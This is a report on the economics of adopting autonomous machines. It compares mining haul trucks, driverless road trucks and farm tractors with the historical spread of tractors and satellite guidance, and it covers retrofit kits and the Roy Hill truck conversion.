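The value of the extra hours depends on whether trucks wear out with use or with age. Suppose a mine needs 575,000 truck hours a year. At 5,750 hours each it needs 100 trucks, and at 7,000 hours it needs 83. At an invented price of $5 million per truck, the smaller fleet costs $85 million less to buy. But if each truck lasts 60,000 hours, as in the earlier example, the smaller fleet wears out sooner. The cost of owning a truck then falls only from about $109 an hour to $105, because the company saves only on interest. If the trucks lasted ten years however hard they worked, the saving would be about $20 an hour.

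The gain is larger where trucks are the bottleneck. If the shovels and the crusher have spare capacity, each extra truck hour brings in ore that the mine would otherwise have sold later or not at all. Heavier use also lowers the hourly cost of the autonomy hardware, since computers and sensors tend to go out of date before they wear out. Spreading the $155,000 over 7,000 hours instead of 5,750 lowers the break-even wage from $30 to about $25, without counting any value from the extra hours.

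### A road truck and the driving-hours rules

Drivers account for a much larger share of costs in road freight than operators do on the Indiana farm. Running a truck cost American carriers an average of $2.336 a mile in 2025, according to ATRI (2026), the trucking industry's research institute. Truckers News' *Trucking's operational costs reached new high of $2.336 per mile in 2025* (2026) reports that this included $0.818 for wages and $0.210 for benefits. Together they come to $1.028 a mile, or 44 per cent of the total.

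Aurora, an American developer of driverless trucks, aims to charge about $0.85 a mile for its driving system, against roughly $1.00 for a human driver. These are the company's own figures, reported in MarketBeat's *Aurora Innovation Touts 250K Incident-Free Driverless Miles, Targets 200+ Trucks in 2026*, although its estimate for the driver is close to ATRI's. Under this arrangement the carrier buys and runs its own trucks and subscribes to the driving system, according to CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026). At ATRI's average cost for a driver, the carrier would save about 18 cents a mile, nearly 8 per cent of the cost of running a truck. That is a large saving for general truckload carriers, which ATRI found earned operating margins below 1 per cent.

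The carrier must pay for the truck's extra hardware out of those 18 cents a mile. ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026) puts the average truck's distance at 85,991 miles a year, so the saving is about $15,300. Over five years at 5 per cent interest, that would cover about $66,000 of hardware. Aurora reports that its trucks are running at a pace of more than 225,000 miles a year (Nordqvist, *Driverless trucks move beyond trials*, 2026). At that pace, the saving would be $40,000 a year, which would cover about $173,000 of hardware on the same terms. When Aurora published its figure, no truck had yet completed a full year at that pace.

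The argument that autonomous trucks could run many more miles starts from American limits on driving hours. A driver may drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour window after 10 hours off duty, and a truck with one driver then stops while the driver rests. The rules apply to the driver, not the truck, so some carriers already have two drivers take turns. For these carriers, autonomy would replace two people but add less running time than it would for a truck with one driver.

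The average truck covers far less ground than driving-hours rules allow. Its 85,991 miles a year come to 236 a day, or a little over four hours at 55 miles an hour. Days off, queues at warehouses and a shortage of freight must account for much of the gap. ATRI found that carriers left about 10 per cent of their trucks without a driver in 2025. Aurora's pace is about 616 miles a day, or 11 hours of driving every day of the year. A carrier that buys a driverless truck gets those hours only if it can find loads to fill them and customers who will load at night. Nordqvist also warns that empty return trips raise a truck's mileage without bringing in revenue.

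Extra miles wear out a road truck much as extra hours wear out a haul truck. ATRI found that carriers spend 28.3 cents a mile on buying or leasing trucks, or about $24,300 a year for the average truck. Spread over 225,000 miles a year, that sum would be 11 cents a mile, a saving equal to the 18 cents a mile saved on the driver. But a truck running that far covers the average truck's five-year distance in under two years. If the carrier then has to replace it, most of the saving on the truck disappears, leaving the saving on the driver and whatever the carrier gains by moving freight faster.

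Aurora's prices may not last. It lost $270 million in the second quarter of 2026 on revenue of $2 million, according to CFi.CN, and for now it mostly sells complete transport at a target of more than $2 a mile. Trucking Dive reports that Aurora expects about $80 million in revenue from the 200 trucks it plans to have by the end of 2026. That is $400,000 a truck, or 200,000 paid miles a year at $2 a mile, so the forecast already assumes heavy use. However, Aurora expects its second generation of hardware to cost less than half as much as the first.

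Driverless trucks save less money per trip on short routes. Kodiak, another American developer, plans to start driverless highway service between Houston and Dallas by the end of 2026, with IKEA as its first customer. The truck would drive itself for 219 miles of a 292-mile delivery, Nordqvist reports. At Aurora's target fee and ATRI's figure for driver cost, those 219 miles would save about $39 a trip. People would still have to drive the other 73 miles, and the saving would disappear if handing over the trailer took about an hour of a driver's time.

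## Slow because blocked, or slow because not yet worth it: tractors and satellite guidance

At the fees that Strine and colleagues assumed, an Indiana grain farmer is better off without autonomy. Another owner might gain from it and still not buy, because the bank refuses a loan, no dealer nearby can repair the machine, or nobody in the district has seen one at work. So adoption can be slow because obstacles like these, which economists call frictions, keep owners from a purchase that would pay, or because the purchase doesn't yet pay for most owners.

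An adoption chart looks the same whether farmers are blocked from buying a machine or the machine isn't yet worth buying. Suppose 100 of a region's 1,000 farms have an autonomous tractor. If the tractor would be profitable on 400 farms and the other 300 can't borrow the money to buy one, a loan programme could quadruple adoption. If it would be profitable only on the 100 farms that already have it, cheap loans would encourage other farmers to buy a machine that loses money. Those farmers need a lower price or a better tractor.

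Farmers are slow to replace tractors mostly because replacement is not yet worth it. By Salter's rule, a farmer who keeps an old tractor running could replace it at any time, but doesn't because replacing it would cost more than keeping it.

To tell whether something blocked adoption or the technology was not yet worth buying, one has to compare those who would have gained from it with those who bought it. Economists have done this in detail for the farm tractor, which took about half a century to displace the horse in the United States.

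### Did farmers buy tractors too late?

American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Tractors displaced most of them, and cars displaced some. The inflation-adjusted price of a mid-sized tractor fell steeply in the 1910s, rose a little in the 1930s, and in the 1940s and 1950s was about the same as in the 1920s. Yet tractor numbers grew slowly until 1940 and fast afterwards. If price had determined adoption, farmers should have bought tractors as quickly in the 1920s as they did in the 1940s.

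Sally Clarke argued in 1991 that many farmers without tractors should have bought them. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017) recounts her calculation that in 1929 a tractor was cheaper than horses on any farm of more than 100 acres in the Corn Belt, the corn-growing states of the Midwest. Only about half of the farms above that size had one. Counties where farmers had little cash and heavy mortgages lagged furthest, so Clarke blamed a lack of credit. In her account, tractor sales picked up in the 1930s because President Roosevelt's New Deal supported crop prices and lent farmers money.

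Farm size changed as tractors spread, which a threshold of this kind ignores. Olmstead and Rhode, in *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*, found that larger farms were more likely to buy tractors and that tractors in turn made farms larger. Small farms could also hire a neighbour to plough for them. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that the switch from horses to tractors looks much earlier when treated as a problem of replacing capital. That fits the turnover arithmetic, since a farmer who has decided to buy no more horses still has the ones already bought.

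### A model with nothing in the way

Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014), asked how fast tractors would have spread if nothing had blocked anyone. In their model, farmers can rent any amount of tractor, horse or land and hire any amount of labour, one year at a time. Nobody needs a loan, or enough land to keep a whole tractor busy, and switching costs nothing. Each year farmers choose the most profitable mix, and the farm's output is

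Y = A × z^0.38 × n^0.42 × a^0.20

Here z is power for fieldwork, n is labour on jobs other than handling tractors and horses, a is land, and A is general productivity. Power comes from tractor work, z_k, and horse work, z_h:

z = (0.56 × z_k^0.82 + 0.44 × z_h^0.82)^(1/0.82)

Manuelli and Seshadri estimated an exponent of 0.82 from the historical data, which means tractors and horses are close substitutes. If horse work becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to tractor work, farmers use about 5.5 per cent more tractor work for each unit of horse work. Both kinds of work also need labour, but farmers can reduce it more easily with tractors, so higher wages favour tractors.

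Apart from fuel and repairs, owning a tractor for a year costs its price today minus its resale price next year, discounted for interest. As in the waiting rule, that cost is high when a much better model is about to appear, because the old tractor will then sell for little.

Manuelli and Seshadri then ran their model with actual prices, wages and interest rates for 1910 to 1960. Two of the three forces they tested, tractor quality and wages, mattered a great deal. To measure quality, they used the prices and specifications of almost all tractors on sale between 1920 and 1955 to estimate what buyers paid for features such as horsepower, weight and rubber tyres. By this measure, the quality of the average tractor more than doubled and the price of a given quality fell by about a third, though neither change was visible in the flat price. When they held quality at its 1910 level, the model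 predicted far too few tractors in every decade.

Manuelli and Seshadri give wages even more weight in explaining the delay. Farm wages stagnated until about 1930, fell by half by 1934, and doubled in the 1940s, which made horses expensive to use because they needed so much labour. With wages held at their 1910 level, the model produced about 30 per cent too few tractors in the late 1950s. Horse prices had hardly any effect, because they were a small part of the cost of using horses.

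With all three included, the model closely follows the S-curve of tractor numbers, which suggests that tractors spread slowly because for many years they weren't worth buying on most farms. But the fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Manuelli and Seshadri chose some parameters to match the numbers of tractors and horses, relative to output, in 1910 and 1960, and adjusted A every year to reproduce actual farm output. Only the path between the two dates tests the theory. The better evidence is that the model also roughly tracks farm employment and land prices, which they had not tried to match, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.67.

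Manuelli and Seshadri's model leaves out adjustment costs, but they acknowledge that averaging prices and wages over five years partly stands in for them. After 1940, horses disappear faster in the model than they did in reality, possibly because farmers kept animals they already owned for jobs that tractors did badly.

A model without obstacles can fit the national figures even if obstacles delayed many individual farmers. It also takes the improvement of tractors as given, so it can't show whether manufacturers might have built better ones sooner.

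### A tractor that could not work in corn

Gross objects that a single national index of quality hides how much a tractor's usefulness depended on the crop. The first commercially successful tractor, Ford's Fordson of 1917, could pull a plough through bare soil and a harvester through wheat. But corn farmers also had to drive between the rows to kill weeds while the plants were growing. The Fordson would have crushed the corn because it sat too low and its wheels were a fixed distance apart.

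A 1922 study that Gross cites found that such tractors could do 77 per cent of the field operations for common grains but only 38 per cent for row crops. A corn farm with a tractor still needed four to six horses for the jobs the tractor couldn't do, and five or six horses could work the whole farm without one. A farmer who bought a tractor would have kept feeding nearly all the horses.

The solution, a general-purpose tractor, was slow to arrive. International Harvester, a large maker of farm machinery, was working on one by 1919. Its executives voted to stop funding the project in 1921, and it survived on money that the company's president had set aside. The tractor went on sale in 1925 as the Farmall, with high clearance, adjustable wheels and a shaft that powered implements. Of the tractors that the four main manufacturers built, 96 per cent were the old fixed type from 1917 to 1928,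 but more than 85 per cent were general-purpose models from 1933 to 1940.

If this change mattered, tractors should have reached wheat country before corn country. Gross tested this with farm census data from 1,033 counties in twelve Midwestern states. He used each county's crops in 1925, before the change, so that tractor purchases could not have influenced the choice of crop. Between 1925 and 1930, the share of farms with a tractor rose by 0.4 percentage points more for every extra percentage point of farmland in wheat. A county with 40 per cent of its land in wheat gained about 16 points more than a county with none. Land in corn made no difference. In the 1930s the pattern reversed, and by 1940 the corn counties had caught up.

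The pattern held when Gross controlled for farm size, horses, labour costs, mortgage interest, debt, distance from manufacturers' branches and New Deal spending. The 1940 census, which recorded the age of each farm's newest tractor, is consistent with this. Among farms with tractors, those in wheat counties were much more likely to have a newest tractor from before 1930, while those in corn counties were much more likely to have one from after 1935.

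Gross also doubts Clarke's explanation. Farmers in the Dakotas were among the first to buy tractors in the 1920s, even though wheat prices had collapsed and foreclosure rates were near 50 per cent. By 1930 about 80 per cent of Midwestern farms had a car, but only 25 per cent had a tractor. Ford and International Harvester offered tractor buyers credit. These facts make a general shortage of credit unlikely. But county averages can't show how many farmers banks turned away, and Gross accepts that financing matters for large purchases.

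The two studies agree more than they first seem to. A tractor wasn't worth buying for a corn farm in 1922, as Manuelli and Seshadri would say, but that was because it couldn't do the whole job. An earlier Farmall would have helped a great deal, and cheaper loans only a little. By Gross's estimate, about 32 per cent of Midwestern farms would have had a tractor in 1930, instead of 26 per cent, if tractors had spread through corn country as fast as through wheat country. The labour saved would have equalled a tenth of the region's hired farm work that year. By 1940 the difference would have been small.

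In this case the obstacle may have been with the manufacturers. In Gross's model, a firm first develops a machine for the use that already has suitable implements, because that is cheapest, and only later makes it general-purpose. A general-purpose machine also creates business for the makers of new implements, but its inventor doesn't collect that gain and so has too little reason to invest. Firms that sold both tractors and implements, as International Harvester did, had a stronger reason. Support for research might reduce this kind of delay, but a subsidy to farmers would do little.

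### Cotton and workers hired by the year

Across much of the American South, fewer than 5 per cent of farms had a tractor in 1940. Nobody had yet built a good mechanical cotton picker, so plantations needed many workers at harvest. They secured these workers through yearly contracts with tenants and sharecroppers, who worked the land for a share of the crop. The economic historian Warren Whatley argued that a tractor for spring work would have saved such a plantation nothing, because it had to keep the workers for the autumn anyway.

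Cotton farms in Texas and Oklahoma took up tractors in the 1930s about as fast as much of the rest of the country. They had the same tractors as farms elsewhere in the South and also lacked a mechanical picker, but they could hire migrant workers for the harvest. This is the best evidence that something other than the machine held back the rest of the South. There, a tractor was unprofitable for an individual planter because of how the region hired labour. Whether adoption was blocked or not yet worth it depends on whether one takes those labour contracts as given.

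An autonomous tractor that can only till is in much the same position. It saves an operator's wage on a farm that hires by the hour, but it saves little on a farm that pays someone all year to be sure of having them at harvest. There, it may still free that person for other work.

The doubling of wages in the 1940s helped spread the tractor, but a similar rise would not be enough for autonomy to break even on farms like the one in the Indiana study. Doubling the study's wage of $30 an hour would bring it to $60, far short of the $148 at which autonomy broke even there. Faster adoption on such farms would have to come mostly from cheaper or more capable machines.

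The comparison fails because the two machines replace different things. Horses needed feed and care every day, whether they worked or not, and a farm that sold its last horse no longer had to provide either. By 1944 tractors were saving American farmers about 1.7 billion hours of labour a year, roughly half of which had gone to looking after horses and mules. Removing a tractor's operator saves only the hours that someone would have spent in the cab, and the tractor still needs fuel and repairs.

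### Satellite guidance

Satellite guidance is more like autonomy, since farmers could add it to a tractor they already had. A receiver tracks the tractor's position, and the system steers along parallel lines so that the tractor doesn't miss strips or cover them twice. Early versions, called light bars, only showed the driver which way to turn.

*Precision Agriculture in the Digital Era* (McFadden, Njuki and Griffin, 2023) uses US Department of Agriculture surveys to trace the spread of satellite guidance. In 2001 farmers used guidance on 5.3 per cent of the land planted with corn. The table gives the latest figures for four crops. The shares of land come from the USDA Economic Research Service's *Most row crop acreage is now managed using auto-steer and guidance systems*, and the shares of farms come from McFadden and colleagues.

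| Crop and year | Planted land worked with guidance | Smallest farms that use it | Largest farms that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn, 2016 | 58.4% | 10% (under 200 acres) | 73% (over 1,725 acres) |
| Winter wheat, 2017 | 55.9% | 7% (under 300 acres) | 82% (over 3,140 acres) |
| Soybeans, 2018 | 54.5% | 11% (under 310 acres) | 68% (over 3,430 acres) |
| Cotton, 2019 | 64.5% | 50% (under 1,150 acres) | 67% (over 4,500 acres) |

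The figures for corn and wheat include light bars, which the surveys stopped counting in 2018. There was still a gap between large and small farms in 2023, when 70 per cent of large crop farms and 52 per cent of midsize farms used automatic steering, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Precision agriculture use increases with farm size and varies widely by technology*. Only 9 per cent of small farms did, according to Trucking Dive's sister site for agriculture.

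Farm size seems to matter more than the crop. Many small cotton farms use guidance, but a "small" cotton farm can have more than 1,000 acres. Among corn farms of 890 to 1,725 acres, 53 per cent used guidance, nearly the same rate as small cotton farms.

Cost explains much of this. In 2018, soybean growers put the price of replacing their guidance equipment at $20,165 on average, plus yearly fees of $1,154. With the purchase price spread over ten years at 5 per cent interest, the total is about $3,770 a year, or $3.40 an acre on a farm of 1,105 acres. On 200 acres the same equipment would cost about $19 an acre, although a small farm might need less of it. A small farm without guidance therefore probably goes without because it has too little land to spread the cost over, not because it is blocked.

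In the 1990s machinery manufacturers seldom offered digital equipment, so a farmer who wanted it had to buy and fit it separately. By the 2010s most of it came as standard on new machines. McFadden and colleagues don't separate add-ons from factory equipment in their figures, but tractor turnover sets a rough limit on the factory share. The farm censuses suggest that tractors of 100 horsepower or more built between 2003 and 2017 made up about two-fifths of the stock in 2017. Because newer tractors cover more ground, they might have worked well over half the land. But many of them were built before guidance was standard, so add-ons must have supplied a good part of the 58 per cent adoption that guidance had reached on corn by 2016.

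### Why guidance spread, and what it paid

Terry Griffin, one of the three economists, told K-State Research and Extension (2023) that the most popular technologies usually have "automated" in their names. They make the job easier, and the farmer doesn't have to understand how they work. Soil maps, by contrast, give a farmer information that someone has to interpret and act on, and in every survey farmers used them on less than a quarter of the land.

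The financial gain from guidance seems to be small. A 2016 study by the USDA Economic Research Service estimated that guidance raised an average corn farm's operating profit by 2.5 per cent and its net returns, after overheads, by 1.5 per cent. In the raw data for cornfields in ten Midwestern states, farms with guidance used 49 per cent fewer hours of labour per acre than farms without it. But they are also larger and have wider machines, so guidance can't account for the whole gap. The 2016 study found no significant difference in labour per bushel.

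Fiechter, Brewer and colleagues (2025), in *Farm Efficiency and Precision Agriculture Technology*, tried to get round this problem by comparing each farm with itself over time. They had accounts from 570 Kansas farms for 2002 to 2022. For each farm and year, they worked out the lowest cost at which a blend of the best farms could have earned the same revenue, and divided it by the farm's actual cost. A score of 1 means that no blend did better. They then estimated

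E_it = α + β × B_it + δ_i + τ_t + ε_it

where E_it is the score of farm i in year t and B_it shows which combination of technologies it had. The term δ_i absorbs whatever is permanent about the farm, such as a good manager, and τ_t whatever is common to the year, such as drought. The error ε_it covers the rest, and β is the change in score that goes with having the technology.

Of seventeen combinations of precision agriculture technologies, only two were associated with higher efficiency on average: guidance alone, and soil sampling together with yield monitors, which measure the harvest as the combine moves. In *Extracting Value from Precision Agriculture Technology is Difficult*, Fiechter (2026) attributes the result for guidance to how little there is to learn, since it works largely by itself once installed. Farmers have had decades to learn to use yield monitors and soil sampling. Among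 the least efficient farms, five combinations were associated with gains.

The result for guidance is encouraging but may not hold up. With seventeen combinations tested, one might pass a statistical test by luck, and most combinations that included guidance showed no gain. Fiechter thinks the cost of the other equipment cancelled any benefit. Guidance also often came with a new tractor, so Fiechter and colleagues can't rule out that the tractor made the difference.

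Their method would also miss part of what farmers were buying. It values a farmer's unpaid labour at average family living costs, so saving an hour or having a less tiring day doesn't improve the score. Nearly 80 per cent of the sample used guidance by 2022, and for an owner who spends long spring days at the wheel, comfort may have justified a cost of a few dollars an acre even if profit barely changed.

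### How far autonomy can follow guidance

Companies that sell autonomy favour satellite guidance as a precedent. In The Western Producer's *Autonomous equipment may follow GPS trendline*, Dinen Subramaniam, who manages the launch of AGCO's OutRun kit, said autonomy is now where guidance was before 2004. He cited a Purdue University survey in which dealers put guidance adoption at about 4 per cent in 2004 and 77 per cent in 2022. If autonomy followed the same path from today, it would be common on large farms in the 2040s, much sooner than tractor turnover alone would allow.

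Autonomy currently costs much more than guidance. The fees that Strine and colleagues thought likely come to about $27 an acre each year, roughly eight times the cost of guidance on a farm of 1,105 acres. The spread of guidance shows that farmers will buy an add-on with a small financial return if it is cheap and makes the day easier, but it gives no reason to expect the same at $27 an acre.

Guidance was also useful while it was still imperfect because the driver stayed at the wheel. If the signal dropped out or a ditch appeared, the driver took over, and the system still saved seed and fuel on the rest of the field. An autonomous tractor that meets something it can't handle stops until somebody comes. If that happens often, a person has to stay nearby, which removes most of the saving in wages. Subramaniam himself expects farmers to start with jobs such as tillage and pulling grain carts,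 and to keep control of sowing and harvesting for years, because a small error there could cost them much of a year's profit.

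## Autonomy built into new machines and autonomy added to old ones

Satellite guidance spread faster than tractors wear out because farmers could add it to tractors they already had. Whether autonomy can do the same depends on how much of it has to be built in at the factory. Economists call technology "embodied" if an owner can get it only by buying a new machine. Embodied autonomy can spread only as owners replace their machines, a limit that doesn't apply to autonomy added to machines already in use.

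Most products fall between fully built-in and fully added autonomy. The field robot in FAO's *ROBOTTI 150D*, which sells for about €180,000, is close to the built-in extreme because the buyer has to take the whole machine. Steering guidance is close to the added extreme, since John Deere sells it as a hardware kit for machines already on the farm, with a licence at $950 a year. In the middle are "autonomy-ready" machines, which leave the factory with some of the wiring and mountings and become autonomous when the owner buys the rest. The label can be misleading, as with a disk harrow that Deere sells as autonomy-ready although it cannot work behind a driverless tractor until the farmer adds a satellite receiver (Miller, 2025, *Deere Offers New Autonomous Upgrades*).

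### What a kit needs from the machine

A retrofit kit has to take over everything the person in the cab does, beginning with the controls. On an old tractor, the driver works the machine through levers, cables and hydraulic lines, so a kit must add a motor or valve wherever a computer needs to act. Many newer machines are drive-by-wire, meaning the controls send electronic signals to valves, and a kit can send the same signals over the machine's internal data network.

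Even fairly modern tractors need some extra parts to drive themselves. Deere's kit includes brake valves, according to AgriNews' *John Deere brings autonomous tillage operation to farmers* (2025). The American start-up Sabanto converts smaller, simpler tractors, which need more parts. Future Farming lists actuators for the brakes and the hitch, valves for steering and hydraulics, and a sensor for the angle of the front wheels, though the exact parts depend on the model. AGCO's OutRun kit avoids some of this work by fitting only tractors with continuously variable transmissions, which a computer can probably control without working a clutch or changing gear.

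An autonomous system also has to control the implement, raising it at the end of a row and detecting when it breaks or clogs. Sabanto's system operates the hitch, the hydraulic outlets and the shaft that powers implements, and reads sensors on the implement. Deere sells a separate kit for the implement, with lights for night work and a mast for a second satellite receiver, so that the system can track the implement's position as well as the tractor's.

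An autonomous machine also needs positioning, sensors and a computer. Large tractors often already have positioning for guidance. A Deere manager told AgriNews that guidance directs the tractor's route and the cameras detect obstacles. Deere mounts 16 cameras on the cab roof, and processors on the tractor analyze the images. OutRun uses radar, which works well in dust, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and works well at night.

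Finally, the machine must be able to stop safely when something goes wrong. OutRun has shut-off buttons on both sides of the tractor, and Sabanto's kit has a radio switch that stops the tractor remotely. A stationary tractor in a field is rarely dangerous, so stopping in place is usually enough.

### Kits for tractors

| Kit | Tractors it fits | Jobs with an empty cab | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deere, second generation | Deere 8R and 8RX from mid-2020, 9R and 9RX from 2022 | Tillage with certain Deere tools | Not published |
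| OutRun (AGCO) | Deere 8R from 2014; Fendt 900 planned for 2026 | Driving a grain cart in the field; tillage and similar work | Hardware price plus yearly fee, amounts not published |
| Steward (Sabanto) | 19 Deere, Kubota and Fendt models in 2024 | Mowing, tillage, mechanical weeding | On request |

Deere introduced its first autonomous tillage system in 2022. John Deere (2025) announced the second generation after five years of work with test customers. AgWeb's *John Deere Introducing Next Generation Perception Autonomy Kits* (2025) reports that the new system raised the working speed by 40 per cent, to 12 miles an hour, and that dealers would have only a few kits in 2025, with a full launch in 2026. The kit fits the newest tractors and works only with fairly new Deere tillage tools. John Deere's 2026 upgrade handbook lists field cultivators from 2017, chisel ploughs from 2019 and one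 type of disk harrow from 2023. A farmer with a suitable 2021 tractor and another company's disk harrow can't use it. Deere is steadily adding tools, and AgWeb's *Faster Tillage, Smarter Spraying* reports kits for one of its rippers, which loosen deep soil, back to 2016.

OutRun began with the grain cart. The combine driver calls the cart with a tablet, unloads into it on the move, and sends it to wait near the lorry. *OutRun Harvest with Autonomous Technology* (2025), from PTx Trimble, the AGCO joint venture that sells the kit, explains that the cart needs no new hardware, but somebody still has to get into the tractor to empty the cart into the lorry. Ridley's *PTx Trimble OutRun Expanded for Autonomous Tillage in 2025* (2025) reported that a tillage version was due that year, but by September the company expected it in the third quarter of 2026.

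OutRun's pricing has changed too. Farm Show's *Retrofit Turns Tractors Autonomous* describes a trial in which farmers paid a yearly subscription plus a fee for each hour the cart was moving, which was about 30 per cent of the time the combine was harvesting. The later version has a one-off hardware price and a yearly fee, with no charge per hour or acre. This could change the result for the Indiana farm, which came out about $12,200 a year ahead in the likely case before fees. A yearly fee below that for all its machines would leave it slightly better off than with drivers. The company projects that farms of only 900 acres could recover the subscription and hourly fees within two years, mostly through faster harvests. That is a seller's forecast, but it is plausible for the Nebraska couple Farm Show describes, who harvest alone and both have to walk to a cart parked in the middle of the field.

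Sabanto converts tractors of about 100 horsepower, which Deere's kit and OutRun don't cover. Installation takes a day. According to The Western Producer's *Sabanto adds more compatible models* (2024), the company said it could add any model in 90 days. Its customers were often too busy to answer their tractors' messages, so it began offering to answer them by subscription. One employee was looking after about 12 tractors on five farms. If all 12 were running at once, each would take five minutes of her time per hour, close to the six minutes that Strine and colleagues assumed in their likely case. This is the best evidence so far that their assumption is realistic, although the farmer still has to go out to the field when a tractor needs hands-on help. Carbon Robotics, which sells a kit for mid-sized and large Deere tractors, also monitors the converted tractors from its own centre and deals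 with stops caused by obstacles such as a coyote or an irrigation pipe, according to Vision Systems Design's *Carbon Robotics Launches Autonomous Tractor Kit*.

With no published prices for the kits, the best guide is the $30,000 to $60,000 per machine that Strine and colleagues assumed. Robotics 24/7's *Kubata chooses Sabanto to retrofit its M5 tractors with self driving capabilities* gives a starting price of about $50,763 for the Kubota that Sabanto first converted. A $40,000 kit would add almost 80 per cent to the cost of that tractor, but less than 5 per cent to the cost of the $850,000 tractors that pull the widest seed drills. Kits for small tractors therefore have to be much cheaper, or let the farm avoid buying a large tractor.

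Quint Pottinger, a Kentucky farmer, planted his whole 2,000-acre crop in 2026 with an add-on autonomy kit. Morgan reports that after three years of drought he had already cut fertiliser, staff and equipment, and that after a conversation with his lender he had to cut costs further or get out. He bought a smaller tractor and an eight-row planter and ran them without a driver from about six in the morning until midnight. He managed the operation himself instead of having a company run it for him.

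The long day lets a farmer plant the same land with a smaller machine. With rows 30 inches apart, an eight-row planter covers a strip 20 feet wide. At five miles an hour, and planting 70 per cent of the time, it plants about 8.5 acres an hour. In an 18-hour day that is about 150 acres, so 2,000 acres take 13 days. With one driver working ten hours a day, the same planter would need 24 days, and a farmer who had only two weeks of dry soil would need a larger one. Autonomy here saves the cost of a larger machine as well as an operator, which is the argument Shockley and colleagues made for small machines. One farmer's season is weak evidence, particularly from a farm under such pressure, and he still harvests with a driver in the combine.

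### Seventy-eight haul trucks at Roy Hill

The largest well-documented conversion is at Roy Hill, an iron ore mine in the Pilbara region of Western Australia. Its haul trucks were made by Caterpillar and Hitachi. Truck makers generally design their autonomous systems for their own trucks, so relying on them could have left the mine running two systems on the same roads. Roy Hill wanted one system for both makes, and in February 2020 it signed a contract with the Swedish equipment maker Epiroc to convert 77 trucks.

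Several companies shared the work. ASI Mining, in which Epiroc had held a 34 per cent stake since 2018, supplied the software that drives the trucks and directs traffic. The component maker Danfoss provided the drive-by-wire conversion, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Epiroc orders 77 giant autonomous mining truck systems from ASI* (2020). According to MQ World (2020), Epiroc would work with Hitachi and its software subsidiary to convert the trucks and link the new system to the mine's existing fleet management system. Radlink, which Epiroc later bought, helped with the communications network. The plan was to test up to eight trucks first and convert the rest from mid-2021.

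| Date | Trucks | Rock moved without drivers, running total |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | Contract for 77 | none |
| July 2021 | Continuous autonomous running begins | none |
| January 2023 | 10 converted | not published |
| October 2025 | 78 converted, 60 of them in autonomous service | over 250 million tonnes |
| January 2026 | 78 converted | over 300 million tonnes |
| November 2026 | 78 converted | over 500 million tonnes |

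The dates and tonnages come from Epiroc, Epiroc (2025), Epiroc's *LinkOA delivers at scale* (2026) and The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026). The 2023 truck count comes from Oates's *Roy Hill rolls out driverless trucks to create world's largest autonomous mine* (2023).

Getting the first ten trucks to work took almost three years. The other 68 took two years and nine months, about two trucks a month. The system has moved half of its total rock since October 2025, when the fleet was nearly complete. Most of the early delay therefore came from developing and proving the system. Another mine of the same size could presumably go faster, but at two trucks a month it would still need more than three years.

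Roy Hill had converted its whole fleet by October 2025 and put three-quarters of it into autonomous service. If a haul truck lasts 12 years, as assumed earlier, a mine that bought only autonomous replacements from February 2020 would have had just under half its fleet autonomous by then. But a mine's trucks are often about the same age. Roy Hill shipped its first ore in 2015, so many of its trucks may have been close to ten years old when the conversion finished. In that case, waiting to replace them would have brought little autonomy before the late 2020s and then a great deal at once. Converting trucks that old makes sense only if the mine expects to rebuild them and run them for much longer, or can move the autonomy equipment to their replacements.

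The mine seems to have needed fewer trucks than it first planned to convert. The 2023 plan was for 96, including 18 Hitachis of a smaller model that are missing from the final count of 78. The companies have not explained the change. The mine may have been able to do without the smaller trucks, since a fleet 19 per cent smaller fits the gain in working hours of about 20 per cent that Langford and Pitts give for autonomous trucks. Or the smaller model may not have been worth converting. Oates reports the companies' claim, without a figure, that the first converted trucks were more productive than the conventional ones.

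Ore shipments did not grow. Argus estimates them at 66 million tonnes in 2022, 66.6 million in 2023 and 63.7 million in 2024. Something other than trucks, such as the processing plant, railway or port, probably limited output. If so, the benefit to the mine was lower costs and safer work.

The cost is only partly public. KHL's *Epiroc wins order for world's largest single autonomous mine* reports an order of about 70 million Australian dollars ($46 million) in early 2023 for some of the 96 trucks then planned. Spread over all 96, that is about $480,000 a truck. The true figure was higher, because the order covered only some of the trucks and excluded the earlier work and the yearly payments that Epiroc expects to receive. The mine also had to modify more than 200 other vehicles that share the roads with the trucks. The total cost per truck may be close to the $1 million assumed in the haulage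 example, which is still a fraction of the price of a new truck.

At the time of that order, the project was due to run until 2024, but it took about a year longer. Customers may find the next conversion easier, and smaller sites are starting to try conversion. In June 2026 the building-materials company Heidelberg Materials ordered an adapted version of the system for an Australian quarry (Cassels, 2026, *Epiroc to deploy LinkOA for driverless haulage at Australian quarry*).

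### Why road trucks come from the factory

Retrofit kits could in principle suit long-distance road trucks, and developers of autonomous trucks began by adding sensors and computers to ordinary ones. But for regular driverless service, the industry has moved towards trucks that the manufacturer designs for autonomy, mainly because of what happens when a part fails.

In ten seconds, a tractor at 12 miles an hour covers 54 metres of empty field, while a loaded truck at 65 miles an hour covers 290 metres with cars on either side. Stopping in a traffic lane can cause a crash, so after a failure the truck has to reach the shoulder or an exit, and for that it needs steering and brakes that still work. On an ordinary truck the driver is the backup. If the power steering fails, a strong driver can still turn the wheel, and if an electronic brake control fails, the driver can still apply the air brakes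 with the pedal. Without a driver, the truck needs a second way to steer and brake, with its own power supply and its own connection to the computer, and a way to detect that the first has failed.

Duplicating these systems means changing the steering gear, brakes and electrical system together and testing the result as a whole. Only the truck maker has all the designs, and it will face lawsuits if its steering fails. So a developer of self-driving software usually depends on the manufacturer's cooperation.

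In spring 2025 Aurora began running trucks with nobody at the wheel between Dallas and Houston. Within weeks PACCAR, which had built the trucks, asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat because some parts were prototypes. Aurora thought this unnecessary for safety, but agreed.

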